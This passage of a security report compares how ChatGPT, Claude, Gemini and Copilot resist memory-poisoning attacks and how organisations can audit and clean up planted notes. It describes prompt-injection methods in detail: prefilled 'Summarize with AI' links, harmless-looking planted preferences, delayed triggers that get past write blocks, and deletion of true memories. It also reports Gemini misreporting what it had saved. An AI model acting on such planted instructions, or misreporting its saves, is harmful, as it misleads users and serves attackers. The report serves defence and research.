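OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to LayerX's claim. LayerX says it reported the flaw to OpenAI, but neither its post nor The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) includes a reply. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, saying that prompt injection remains an unresolved problem. His statement is about prompt injection in general and predates LayerX's post, since Willison quoted it on 22 October.

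This claim falls short of grade two because it lacks technical details, vendor confirmation and an announced fix. The retirement of Atlas doesn't settle the claim, because LayerX said the flaw also affected ChatGPT in other browsers.

### Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged

If memory is on, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks neither reads nor writes. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, as updated at the beginning of December 2026, states that the mode "does not change memory". When OpenAI introduced the mode for business and education plans, it called it "deterministic", meaning that fixed rules apply whatever the model decides, but those rules do not restrict memory.

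The mode limits web browsing to cached pages, disables deep research and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or downloading files for analysis. Users can still upload files. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection in a cached page or uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour. It doesn't give memory writes as an example, but the mode adds no protection against them.

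A planted note could also outlast the session. Because users can turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat, a note saved while it was on could later influence a chat with live browsing. Anyone using the mode to examine suspicious files should therefore also switch memory off, or use an unpersonalised temporary chat.

On personal and self-serve business accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks actions in connected apps and live access to outside services when they conflict with its protections. In larger managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay available.

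The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that in this mode ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. The mode leaves memory on, which is consistent with OpenAI's narrower goal of preventing data theft, though people willing to give up live browsing would probably accept losing memory too.

### What Claude, Gemini and Copilot keep separate

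Anthropic has designed Claude not to save memories from chats that used linked financial accounts. This rule is probably meant to protect privacy, but it should also keep out false claims in text that strangers can supply, such as the description on a bank transfer. A buyer would want memory writes to be blocked by data source for email and web pages too, but Claude's rule covers only financial accounts. No one has published a test of the rule against planted text.

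Anthropic has reduced separation elsewhere by letting Claude share memory with Cowork tasks that run in the cloud. A note planted in a chat could therefore carry over into a longer task in which Claude does more than answer questions. If Claude also saves what it learns during such a task, a hostile document opened during the task could affect later chats.

Google gave Gemini Live access to memory and connected apps in 2026. A planted memory is harder to spot in a voice conversation because the user may not be looking at the screen when a notification appears. People also often say "yes" and "thanks" when speaking, and researchers have used such replies to trigger delayed instructions in Gemini. No one has reported a memory attack through Live, and it isn't clear whether Live can save memories or only use them.

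Outlook was one of the versions of Copilot without a memory tool when Rehberger checked. That is sensible because an email assistant regularly reads text from strangers, and an email can't get the model to call a tool it doesn't have. But Microsoft may just not have added memory there yet. The missing tool also doesn't show that notes saved through another version of Copilot would stay out of Outlook.

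### Are the products moving towards separation?

| Date | Change | Effect on separation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent launches without memory | More |
| By autumn 2025 | ChatGPT can't use memory after using a connector | More, but only in that order |
| October 2025 | Atlas includes ChatGPT memory and optional browser memories | Less |
| May 2026 | ChatGPT makes wider use of Gmail for personal answers on paid plans | Less |
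| By June 2026 | Gemini Live has access to memory | Less |
| August 2026 | Claude's memory begins to work in Cowork | Less |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT's temporary chats can use existing memories | Less for reads; writes remain blocked |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT's locked chats keep new messages out of regular chats | More for writes |

Companies are generally moving away from keeping memory separate from these modes, and ChatGPT's handling of email is the clearest example. In autumn 2025, opening an email through a connector made memory unavailable for the rest of the chat. By October 2026, OpenAI listed content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources for memory. The earlier restriction may still apply to the memory tool, but other people's emails can now inform some of what ChatGPT remembers.

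Vendors have a good reason to connect memory to agents. OpenAI gives the example of someone shopping for equipment to go with an underwater photography setup. With memory, ChatGPT can recommend products that fit the user's camera instead of only giving general buying advice. An agent that places the order would need this information even more.

It is hard to say how much less useful an agent would be if it were blocked from reading memory, because OpenAI's published scores compare its memory systems from 2024, 2025 and 2026 with one another, and don't compare an agent with and without memory. The loss must also vary by task, since booking a trip depends on personal preferences far more than summarising a public report does.

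Blocking only writes should inconvenience users much less than switching memory off entirely. The agent can still use saved details about the user's camera, and the user can save anything worth keeping in an ordinary chat afterwards. A personalised temporary chat in ChatGPT already works this way. OpenAI could make this the default for agent tasks and for any chat that opens a stranger's file. Old planted notes would still be a problem, but the agent wouldn't add new ones.

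## Attacks that the shipped controls do not stop

Some attacks on memory would work even if an assistant refused to save anything during agent tasks or after opening a stranger's file. A prefilled-prompt link puts an outsider's words in the user's message. A planted preference may contain nothing that a filter for malicious text would catch. A background summary needs no save command, so there is none for software to refuse. Users carry out imports themselves, and deleting a true memory leaves no new text to inspect.

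### Links that fill in the user's message

A write block for untrusted content works only if the software can identify which text came from outside. A prefilled prompt can get past the block because, once the user or the web page submits it, the model receives it as an ordinary request.

According to the copy of Claude's April 2026 instructions in Embrace The Red, Anthropic told the model always to use its memory tool when the user asked it to remember something, and described confirming without saving as lying to the user. That is a good rule for honest requests, but Claude would have had no obvious reason to treat a prefilled request differently. The instructions were for the older memory design.

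#### Microsoft's count of promotional links

The best evidence of real attempts is a study published in February 2026. Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" elsewhere in the same post) meant to promote a company by getting it into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

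The links were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button or a share link. The prompt asked the assistant to summarise an article and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts contained full advertising copy, including product features and selling points. Microsoft adds that many of these sites have comment sections, and that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers post there.

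Ready-made tools help explain the spread. CiteMET, a free code package, adds the buttons to a website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names a second tool, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links. Both are marketed as search-engine optimisation for language models, so an employee who uses one may not think of it as an attack.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successful writes. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved anything or how the results differed between products. It also doesn't give the total number of links reviewed, so its count doesn't show how common the practice is. A sample of email would miss a link behind a website button unless someone also emailed that link.

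The only stored note in the study comes from Microsoft's demonstration with a fictitious website. According to The Decoder, the button in the screenshots linked to Perplexity, so the note may not come from any of the four vendors compared here. The Decoder also reports that, according to Microsoft, nearly every major assistant is vulnerable. Microsoft itself said only that it saw attempts against several assistants and that the attempts' effectiveness varied by platform and over time.

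The demonstration shows how a command can be saved as a fact about the user. The link carried an instruction to remember the site as the best source of productivity advice. The saved entry, dated 29 January 2026 and filed under "Interests", recorded the site as the user's preferred source. A rule against storing commands, such as Claude's, would not exclude that entry.

#### OpenAI's protection against automatic sending

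ChatGPT used to submit the prompt in such a link as soon as the page loaded. Tenable reported this on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI said on 30 April that a fix had reached all users, but Tenable found the problem was still there on 6 May. OpenAI asked for more information and ideas, then reported a new protection on 11 July. This control should therefore be dated to July 2025, not April.

The July protection relies on a label that browsers attach to each request, showing whether it came from the same website, another site or directly from the user, such as through a typed address. ChatGPT can use the label to avoid automatically submitting a prompt when the user has followed a link from another site. A link opened from a desktop mail program may be harder to recognise, because the browser may treat it as a typed address. Tenable doesn't say how OpenAI handles that case, which matters because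 Microsoft found its examples in email.

Tenable's advisory includes no retest after 11 July, so this is grade two evidence. In November 2025, Tenable still listed the automatic link among the seven vulnerabilities and techniques in its HackedGPT post, but did not say whether the link had been fixed.

No one has published a comparison of how the four vendors handle such links in late 2026. The latest evidence differs by product:

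| Assistant | Latest dated evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI reported protection against automatic sending in July 2025 | Whether links opened from a mail program get the same protection |
| Consumer Copilot | Microsoft patched the self-running CoSnitch link in August 2026 | Whether a link can still fill the text box |
| Claude | In the Claudy Day attack, disclosed in 2026, the user had to press Enter. Anthropic fixed the flaw that hid part of the prompt | Whether Claude treats prefilled text differently when it decides to save |
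| Gemini | Microsoft's list of link formats from February 2026 doesn't include it | Whether a comparable link exists |

Making the user press Enter reduces the risk, but someone who has just clicked a summary button expects to see a prompt and may not read to the end of it.

A better control would mark the message as outside content and block memory writes until the user approves the exact note. The vendor can do this because its own page takes the prompt from the web address, so its software can identify where the text came from. A block like Gemini's might also stop many of the promotional prompts, because they make the assistant open an article. It would miss a prompt that saved the note before opening the page or didn't open one at all.

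### Preferences that look harmless

A filter checks for signs of an attack, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions or an address that would receive stolen data, and a preference for one supplier contains neither. The Decoder describes a Microsoft screenshot of Copilot's settings in which one sample entry is that the user thinks Microsoft is the best company. A promotional note from an outsider would look the same as that entry.

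*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on two kinds of planted text. The first contains a recognisable command or trigger. The second reads as ordinary fact, such as a network guide that describes re-entering a password at a certain address as standard procedure. The best detector, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the first kind but only 42.5% of the second. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks almost closed its gap between the two, but it then caught fewer than half of either kind. The detectors were research tools, not the vendors' own filters.

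#### Documents tested on the live websites

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues provide the most recent public evidence that documents could write to the memory of commercial assistants. They added instructions to ordinary documents and tried 25 examples on each vendor's live website. The paper doesn't include Copilot.

| Product and model | False memories saved |
|---|---|
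| ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 24 of 25 |
| Claude, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 of 25 |
| Gemini, 3.1 Pro | 16 of 25 |

The researchers chose examples that had already worked in their laboratory, so these numbers aren't success rates for attacks in general. In their laboratory tests, Claude was much harder to attack than ChatGPT, a difference the table doesn't show. The table does show that none of the three products dependably blocked memory writes from uploaded documents at the time. For ChatGPT, this evidence is more recent than Tenable's demonstration on GPT-4o.

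The Gemini result is surprising because Rehberger needed a delayed trigger to get past Google's block, while Pulipaka and colleagues designed their attack to work from a single document without further conversation. Google may have changed the block, or the block may never have covered this form of request. The paper doesn't describe the website chats in enough detail to settle this.

Gemini's replies about what it had saved were unreliable. In some runs it replied that it couldn't form memories, although the feature was on. In others it reported saving a memory that the researchers couldn't find in the list. Anyone checking whether an attack worked should therefore look at the memory page and not rely on the reply.

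The tests predate the redesigns of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026 and Claude's in July. Nobody has published a repeat on the newer versions.

#### The request to save can give an attack away

A filter may be able to catch the sentence that gets the assistant to save a note, even when the note itself is harmless. Pulipaka and colleagues tried different wordings and found that GPT-5.4 saved the note in 97.5% of trials when the text directly asked it to, but in only 8.3% when the text merely mentioned the fact. An attacker therefore usually had to include a recognisable request.

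That advantage shrinks if an assistant saves useful details without being asked. Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, and found that HERMES, which had a broader policy on what to remember, stored plain false facts far more often. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all save some details unprompted, so their vendors face the same trade-off between convenience and safety.

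In the researchers' tests, planted notes rarely affected later conversations on unrelated subjects. A false preference for an accounting package could therefore go unnoticed for months, until the user asks about accounting.

The control most likely to catch these notes is a check on where the information came from. If a preference appears in a document and the user never stated it, the assistant should ask before saving it, however harmless it looks. Dash and colleagues likewise recommend adding defences at the point where the agent writes to memory and recording each entry's source.

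### Memory drawn from past chats

Blocking the memory tool does not stop a background summary or a search from bringing back part of a poisoned chat, because neither one calls that tool. No one has published an attack on the chat-history systems of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so the evidence comes from attacks on research software.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November by researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, is the latest study of these attacks. The researchers gave an agent a series of ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. They added false instructions to a single result from one of the agent's tools and did not interfere again. After each task, the software wrote a record of it to memory. All five open-source memory systems tested were susceptible, to different degrees. Rewriting the planted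 text to suit each system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

#### What the background process reads

In *MemoryDojo*, the record of each task includes the output of the agent's tools, so text from a hostile email can go straight into the memory system. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a narrower design, in which the memory manager receives only the user's question and the assistant's reply. An attack that hid a false claim in a document still worked in most trials with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The claim could reach memory if the assistant repeated it in its reply.

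A vendor could go further and let the process learn only from the user's own messages. This would stop claims that enter through documents or replies, but not those from a prefilled link, because the link's text arrives as the user's message. It would also lose useful context, such as which of the assistant's suggestions the user accepted.

Attackers may not need to give the agent an instruction. Dash and colleagues repeated a false claim across several sources and found that agents treated the repetition as a sign of importance when they condensed a long session. They also point out that an attacker can make a text long enough to trigger the condensing step while the false claim is still in the agent's context. When a user is researching suppliers, one company could have a similar effect by repeating a claim across several websites it controls.

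#### Copies of a false memory

Deleting a planted note may not remove its false instruction from memory. In *MemoryDojo*, an agent could retrieve the note, act on it and record the result as a new memory. The software could also rewrite a harmless entry to include the false instruction. Yang and colleagues call this propagation and measure it separately from whether the planted note survives.

The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of each task's record so that old notes aren't copied into new ones. That seems a sensible precaution for a commercial assistant too. A buyer could ask whether the vendor's background process also excludes retrieved memories, and whether it reads files and web pages or only the conversation.

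To catch these attacks, an assistant would need to keep a record of where each claim came from, even after summarising. It could then leave out a claim that came only from a web page, or ask the user about it. Until assistants do this, a temporary or incognito chat is the simplest precaution.

### Imports and shared memory files

An imported false note gets past protection against web pages, because the user supplies the text.

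Anthropic's import feature is a prompt for the old assistant, as Willison noted on 1 March 2026. It works much like Google's, but includes an instruction not to summarise, group or omit any entries. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new prompt forces ChatGPT to reveal everything it knows about you*, the export covers personal details, preferences and instructions about reply style. A planted note could fall into any of these categories, and the requirement for a complete list makes it more likely to be copied accurately.

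HEAL Security reports that Claude merges imported memories with existing ones instead of overwriting them. This protects the user's true notes, but it may make it harder to tell which entries came from the old assistant. A complete list does let the user read the entries one by one, whereas the summary used in Google's import may combine a false claim with true ones.

No one appears to have published an attack test of either import feature. The best control would be a review screen that shows each entry separately, marks it as imported and leaves instructions unselected until the user approves them. Until vendors offer this, users should clean up the old assistant's memory before exporting it and read the text before pasting it.

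Files can carry false memories too, as in Cisco's attack on Claude Code, which OWASP calls MemoryTrap. daily.dev's *Bad memories remain a threat to agentic AI systems*, a summary of a Dark Reading article, adds that attackers could use the planted notes to push compromised changes to other developers. The attack could then reach colleagues who had never opened the project that carried it. Requiring approval inside the assistant would not have helped, because an installation script changed the files.

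### Deleting true memories

An attacker can also do harm by removing information. If an attacker deletes the record of a user's nut allergy, the assistant's next recipe may be dangerous even though its memory contains no false statement.

Rehberger demonstrated memory deletion attacks on ChatGPT in 2024 and on Microsoft 365 Copilot in autumn 2025. In the ZombieAgent research, published in January 2026, uploaded files could still make ChatGPT delete memories. Microsoft reported a fix in December 2025, but no one has published a retest of deletion in Copilot.

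A deletion is harder to notice than a false entry, because the user has to remember what used to be in the memory list. A "Memory updated" line helps only if the user opens it and notices what is missing.

The instructions for Claude's older memory tool, which Embrace The Red reproduces, required Claude to check with the user before removing or replacing an entry. But they also allowed Claude to add an entry that excluded a subject from memory, such as a divorce the user wanted it to forget. An attacker might have used such an entry to suppress a true memory without triggering that check. This is an inference from the instructions, and no one has reported testing it.

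The same tool held at most 30 edits, so an attacker could also have used a document to plant enough false ones to leave no room for the user's own. Each edit could contain up to 100,000 characters, far more than a preference needs.

Confirmation outside the chat would stop most unwanted deletions. ChatGPT's option to restore earlier versions is a second defence, but it only helps users who notice the loss.

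### Delayed triggers on current models

An attacker can use delayed tool invocation to plant a preference or delete a memory. An attack through a prefilled link doesn't need the delay, and the technique doesn't apply to background summaries because they involve no tool call.

The public evidence doesn't show whether delayed triggers still write to memory in the assistants of late 2026. The most useful recent results are these:

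- **ChatGPT, November 2025:** Tenable left instructions in a reply from GPT-5, which acted on them after the user's next message. They leaked data through images and didn't write to memory.
- **Consumer Copilot, spring 2026:** Rehberger's attack through the Edge browser had also waited for a reply from the user. In his retest Copilot blocked the document, so the delayed instruction never got a chance to run.
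- **OpenClaw and HERMES, June 2026:** Dash and colleagues found that OpenClaw saved false notes much more often after a delayed instruction than after an immediate one, in 68% of tests against 18%. Both agents used one open model, GPT-OSS-120B.

In the third study's tests with email, Slack and web pages, the agent had instructions to treat the text as untrusted, so delayed requests were still a practical problem in mid-2026, at least for that model. A write block for the whole chat, like the one researchers proposed for Gemini, should stop such requests whichever model the assistant uses.

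### Which controls work against which attacks

The ratings below are judgements based on published tests and on how each control works. "Stopped" means that the attack should fail if the control works as described and, in the approval column, if the user reads the request. "Untested" means that neither the tests nor the design show clearly whether the control would stop the attack. Approval before a change is included for comparison, because no vendor describes it as a general control for memory.

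| Attack | Text filter | Write block for one turn | Write notice | Temporary chat with memory off | Leak control | Approval before a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled-prompt link | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Missed, because the link opens an ordinary chat | Missed | Stopped |
| Harmless-looking preference in a document | Reduced | Reduced; a delayed trigger can get past it | Reduced | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
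| False claim in history-derived memory | Untested | Missed | Untested | Stopped, unless the user saves the chat | Missed | Missed, if it covers only the memory tool |
| Import or shared memory file | Untested | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Reduced; it can't stop a script that edits the files |
| Deletion of true memories | Reduced | Untested | Reduced | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |

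## Setting and checking memory policy in an organisation

Administrators can switch memory off for everyone in Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, but it is much harder to prove afterwards what an assistant stored and why. Microsoft says changes to Copilot's memory aren't recorded in audit logs, and Anthropic doesn't log members' edits to Claude's memory. It is unclear from OpenAI's current administrator pages whether ChatGPT's logs cover memory.

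The table gives each vendor's position on the dates in its first row.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | ChatGPT Business | Claude Team and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | 14 May 2026 | 1 December 2026; 22 November for logging and deletion | 22 July 2026; 22 November for logging | 23 November 2026 |
| Organisation-wide switch | "Enhanced personalization", for everyone or for one group | "Use shared memory" and "Use improved memory", set by role | Workspace owner's switch | Owner's switch |
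| Starting state for each member | On | Improved memory is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces; otherwise not stated | Not stated | On in most organisations created from 31 October 2026; off in older ones |
| Logging | No audit entries for memory actions | Conversation logs, kept for 30 days | No access to the Compliance Platform | Enterprise only: changes to the owner's switch and access to entries, but not members' edits |
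| Retention | Saved memories stay until someone deletes them | Not stated for memory | Memories survive deactivation of the workspace but not its deletion | A custom period for chats can also cover memory, except project memory |
| Deletion | Switching off keeps saved memories; administrators can delete them | Administrators can delete some data; whether that still includes single memories is unconfirmed | Switching off deletes members' saved memories | Switching off keeps entries; members delete their own |

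For Gemini in Google Workspace, the answers to all five questions are unknown. Turning off Keep Activity may stop Gemini from building memories in Workspace, as it does on personal accounts, but a customer should get Google's answers in writing before letting staff use memory.

### What each switch covers

Administrators control Microsoft Copilot's memory with a setting called Enhanced personalization. It was on by default in May 2026, when Microsoft still described Copilot memory as a preview. When an administrator turns it off, staff see their own controls for custom instructions, saved memories and chat history as off and can't turn them on. Memory is also available to Copilot Chat users without a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, so organisations without licences should check the setting too.

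Administrators can change the memory control with a script through Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface. As of 15 April 2026, Microsoft listed two properties. One turns the control on or off for the whole organisation, and the other turns it off for the members of a single group. An administrator can, for example, switch memory off only for staff who choose suppliers or advise clients, but has to put all of them in the same group.

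The setting governs the notes that Copilot saves during chats and, Microsoft said on 20 April 2026, also allows personalisation from Teams chats, Outlook email, transcripts and connectors. Communication memory, which summarises a user's emails, chats and meetings, depends on this setting. Itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice updated in February 2026, says the feature was on by default for licensed users and that each memory had links to its sources. The links would help someone trace a false claim to a stranger's email. Administrators can't restrict what kind of information goes into Copilot's memory, so they can't use this setting to keep saved preferences while excluding email.

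An organisation that leaves the setting on can also receive new features without making a new decision. Microsoft (2025), in a notice updated on 1 September 2026, scheduled general availability of personalisation from chat history for mid-September and said existing administrator settings would stay as they were.

ChatGPT Enterprise lets administrators set memory by role. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists "Use improved memory" under "Use shared memory" but doesn't explain what "shared" means. OpenAI's business associate agreement, the contract that US health organisations need before giving a supplier patient data, doesn't cover improved memory in healthcare workspaces. For a different permission, OpenAI warns that a second role can still grant access, so it's sensible to check every role a member holds when setting memory too.

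A workspace setting doesn't apply to an employee's personal account. ChatGPT lets people stay signed in to both a work and a personal account and switch between them. Each account has its own memory. Enterprise owners can block this switching.

According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, an employee who joins a ChatGPT Business workspace and merges a personal account brings that account's memories along, and the merge can't be undone. As with an import, employees should review their memories first or keep the accounts separate.

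Whether Claude's memory is on by default depends on when the organisation was first created, so upgrading an older organisation doesn't change its default. In organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, Pacific Time, memory is on by default for each member unless that person had already turned it off with the same account. It isn't on by default in organisations set up for HIPAA (the US health privacy law), on Claude's government platforms or in Claude for Teachers.

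The owner's switch is under Organization settings > Capabilities and is on by default. Owners can use it to block memory for members, but they can't turn memory on for a particular person. On Enterprise plans, members with a custom role also need a role that includes memory. Some memory remains when the switch is off, because Claude Tag and Claude Science have their own memory and some projects keep using theirs.

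### What the logs can prove

In May 2026 Microsoft's documentation said that memory and personalisation actions don't generate audit entries in Purview. Rehberger, who had quoted the same statement a month earlier, wrote in Embrace The Red that having memory on by default without audit logs is "not a defensible posture". It isn't known whether Microsoft has added entries since May. An administrator can check by saving a harmless memory in a test account and searching the audit log for it.

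As of 20 February 2026, Purview automatically logged Copilot interactions for organisations with auditing enabled. The log includes the time, user and application but not the text, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a Microsoft employee's post on the company's security blog. To read prompts and responses, an investigator has to use eDiscovery, Purview's tool for finding and exporting records. Even the full text of a chat may not show whether Copilot changed its memory.

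In a roadmap entry published on 21 August, Microsoft (2026) described a feature that would keep earlier versions of Copilot's memory items for investigations, which is closer to a history of writes. The entry gave September 2026 as the release date but listed the feature as still in development, and there is no confirmation that it shipped. Administrators who find it in Purview should turn it on before they need it, because it probably can't recover versions from before it was turned on.

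OpenAI's Compliance Platform supplies records to Enterprise and Edu customers' own security and legal tools. The *Compliance API documentation* describes logs that nobody can alter, kept for 30 days, and a separate way to query a workspace's current state. The logs include messages from locked chats. To keep logs for more than 30 days, an organisation has to download them regularly. It could also pay for Microsoft Purview's logs of other companies' AI applications, which Microsoft kept for 180 days as of February 2026.

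OpenAI listed memories among the compliance tool's time-stamped records when it launched the tool. The November 2026 page doesn't mention memories, and OpenAI removed the older way to get conversation data on 5 June. Administrators should check the current technical reference to confirm that they can still retrieve memories.

On Enterprise plans, Anthropic logs owners' changes to the organisation-wide memory switch, but not members' edits to memory. Its ordinary logging of access to conversations also applies to memory entries. Team plans have no audit log.

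An administrator may also have to prove that memory was off on a certain date. Claude Enterprise is best for this because its log covers the memory switch. For Copilot, a script could read the Graph setting every day and store the result. Microsoft logs some administrator activity, but its general description doesn't make clear whether this setting is included.

### Retention and the effect of switching off

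Turning memory off deletes members' saved memories in ChatGPT Business, but Copilot's saved memories and Claude's entries stay in storage. OpenAI doesn't state what happens in ChatGPT Enterprise. An administrator who turns memory off in a hurry could therefore destroy evidence of a planted note in ChatGPT Business, or leave one in Copilot or Claude that could take effect again if memory is turned back on.

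Copilot's saved memories have no expiry date, and deleting the chat that produced one doesn't remove it. In May 2026, Purview retention policies didn't apply to memory. If an organisation deleted Copilot chats after three months, a planted memory would remain after the chat it came from was gone. Legal holds don't protect memories, so an employee can delete a planted memory before anyone has copied it.

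Details that Copilot infers from chat history follow different rules. They are deleted within seven days if the user deletes every chat that mentioned them, and after 30 days if an administrator or the user turns the feature off.

If an organisation has a custom retention period for chats and uses what Anthropic calls the new unified Claude experience, Claude deletes any memory entry that hasn't been updated within that period. It can also remove part of an entry and keep the rest. These deletions happen even while memory is off, but they don't affect project memory, which lasts as long as the project does.

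### Microsoft's search for memory links

Microsoft published three search queries along with its study of promotional links. They are for customers of Microsoft Defender for Office 365, which checks email and messages for threats. The first searches links in email, the second searches links in Teams messages, and the third searches clicks recorded by Safe Links, Defender's link-checking service. Each works the same way:

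1. It selects web addresses that contain the name of an assistant or its maker, such as "copilot", "chatgpt", "claude" or "gemini".
2. It decodes the prompt carried in the address.
3. It keeps the link if the prompt contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite".

The queries cover one week unless the administrator selects a longer period, up to 30 days. Someone investigating a click from three weeks ago would get no result with the default setting and might wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

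A match in email or Teams shows that a link was in a message, while a match in the click records connects the link to a user. None of the three searches shows that the assistant ran the prompt or saved anything. Microsoft says only that such links indicate users "could have compromised AI memories".

Some matches will be harmless. For example, a link that asks ChatGPT to summarise an article on the future of memory chips contains two of the seven words. The administrator therefore has to read the decoded prompts. This should be manageable because few ordinary messages contain links with a prompt inside.

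Missed attacks are a more serious problem. The queries don't detect instructions hidden in a web page, document or email, because the link looks normal and contains no prompt to decode. This means they miss the CoSnitch memory attack and all of Rehberger's document attacks. The queries also miss prompts in other languages, prompts that avoid the seven words, and shortened links that hide the assistant's address. They match whole words, so "citations" doesn't count as "citation".

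Buttons on public websites are another gap, and Microsoft's study of email links missed them too. Microsoft suggests applying the same logic to web proxy logs, browser history and records from employees' computers. Organisations that have those records should search them too.

### An employee who clicked three weeks ago

Suppose an employee clicks a "Summarize with AI" link in a supplier's newsletter on 10 November 2026. The link contains a prompt for the assistant to summarise an article and remember the supplier as a trusted source on accounting software. The administrator hears about it on 1 December, 21 days later. Defender's 30-day search and OpenAI's 30-day logs still cover the click, but only for about nine more days.

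The first steps are the same for every product:

1. Run the click query over 30 days, save the result, and read the decoded prompt. Then search email and Teams for the same link, to find out who else received it.
2. Work out which account the link opened. Microsoft's example of a Copilot link leads to copilot.microsoft.com, which Rehberger identifies as the consumer product, and a ChatGPT link may open a personal account.
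3. Copy the chat and the memory entries before changing any setting.
4. Compare the entries with the prompt. A note that names the supplier in similar words is strong evidence of a write, though the employee should be asked whether they also told the assistant about it.

If the work account has no chat from the time of the click, the employee may have used a personal account or closed the page before sending the prompt. The organisation's tools won't reach a personal account, so the employee will have to check that account's memory page.

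#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

The administrator can find the chat in eDiscovery by searching the employee's mailbox for Copilot activity on 10 November. Purview can include the rest of the conversation from 12 hours before a match to 12 hours after it. Temporary chats are available the same way. If the employee has deleted the chat, a retention policy may have kept a copy in a hidden mailbox folder, as Microsoft described in May 2026.

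The memories are in the same mailbox, stored as contacts in a hidden folder called CopilotMemory. A search for contacts therefore returns them mixed with the employee's real contacts. Custom instructions don't appear in eDiscovery, so the employee has to export those. Copilot's information about an employee can also come from sources other than chats. In a test described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025), Copilot had taken the user's job title and location from the organisation's account directory.

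If the planted note is there, the administrator can read it and confirm that the employee had a matching chat. If it is missing, the administrator can't tell without an audit entry whether Copilot never saved it or someone later deleted it. Earlier versions of the memory would help only if Microsoft has released that feature and the organisation had it turned on at the time.

To stop the note from affecting answers, the administrator can add the employee to the group for which Enhanced personalization is off. This doesn't affect colleagues, but it starts the 30-day deletion of details inferred from chat history, so those should be exported first.

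The simplest way to remove the note is for the employee to delete it in the settings. An administrator can also delete it using eDiscovery and Graph Explorer, a web page for sending commands to Microsoft Graph. This requires a role called Search And Purge and removes up to 10 items per mailbox at a time, according to Microsoft's April 2026 instructions. The command deletes everything the search found, so a careless search for contacts could delete real ones. The employee gets no notification, and the items are permanently deleted within about a week.

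The same instructions tell administrators to lift any hold on the mailbox first and restore it afterwards. Since holds don't protect memories, this step may be unnecessary for a single note, and lifting a hold could leave other evidence open to deletion. The employee can avoid that risk by deleting the note themselves.

Copilot may also have inferred the preference from the chat. In June 2026 Microsoft's advice for removing something completely was to delete the saved memory and then turn off personalisation from chat history. Users can instead delete the chats that mention the supplier and leave the feature on.

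#### ChatGPT Enterprise and Business

An Enterprise administrator should download the logs for 10 November immediately. The logs will probably contain the prompt and ChatGPT's reply, and may also include a later chat in which the false preference affected an answer. Only a workspace owner can grant permission to read conversation messages, and arranging this can take time.

Obtaining the memory itself is harder. *Public/Remove-OAIUserMemory.ps1*, a third-party script available on PowerShell Gallery in September 2025, was written to delete a single memory from an Enterprise workspace. This suggests that administrators could delete individual memories then, but it doesn't confirm that they still can. If the current interface doesn't support this, the employee can open the memory page, take a screenshot and delete the note. Turning off memory for the employee's role limits the damage in the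 meantime, although it may affect everyone else with that role.

ChatGPT Business customers have no Compliance Platform and depend on the employee's cooperation. The owner can turn memory off for the whole workspace, but that would delete every saved memory in the company, including the planted note, which the administrator needs as evidence. This makes sense only if many employees clicked the link and the company is willing to lose its saved memories. The chat would remain, so the owner should ask whether ChatGPT could use it after memory is turned back on.

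#### Claude Team and Enterprise

An owner can't open a member's memory in Claude, but the organisation's standard data export includes memory entries and chats, even incognito ones. The owner can use it to compare the link's prompt with what Claude saved. Employees may not realise that an export includes their memories, so the company should tell them before an incident makes an export necessary.

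On an Enterprise plan, the audit log may show whether the owner's switch was off throughout 10 November. If it was, Claude's ordinary memory can't have saved the note that day. If the switch was on, the employee's own setting matters, and Anthropic doesn't describe a log of that setting. Finding the employee's setting off on 1 December doesn't establish that it was off on 10 November.

Turning off memory for the organisation would be a mistake here. Claude would stop using the note, but the employee could no longer view or delete it, and it would become active again when the owner turned memory back on. It's better to export the data first and then have the employee delete the entry while memory is on. A second export can confirm that the entry is gone. The original chat should also be deleted once the administrator has a copy, because Claude may otherwise find it when searching past conversations.

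#### Gemini in Google Workspace

The click query includes links to Gemini, but it is not known what the administrator can do after finding one. The practical course is to ask the employee to save the chat and a copy of whatever Gemini's memory pages show, then delete the note. The administrator should ask Google before 10 December whether Workspace records memory changes and how long it keeps those records, in case the period is 30 days.

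#### Answers given in the meantime

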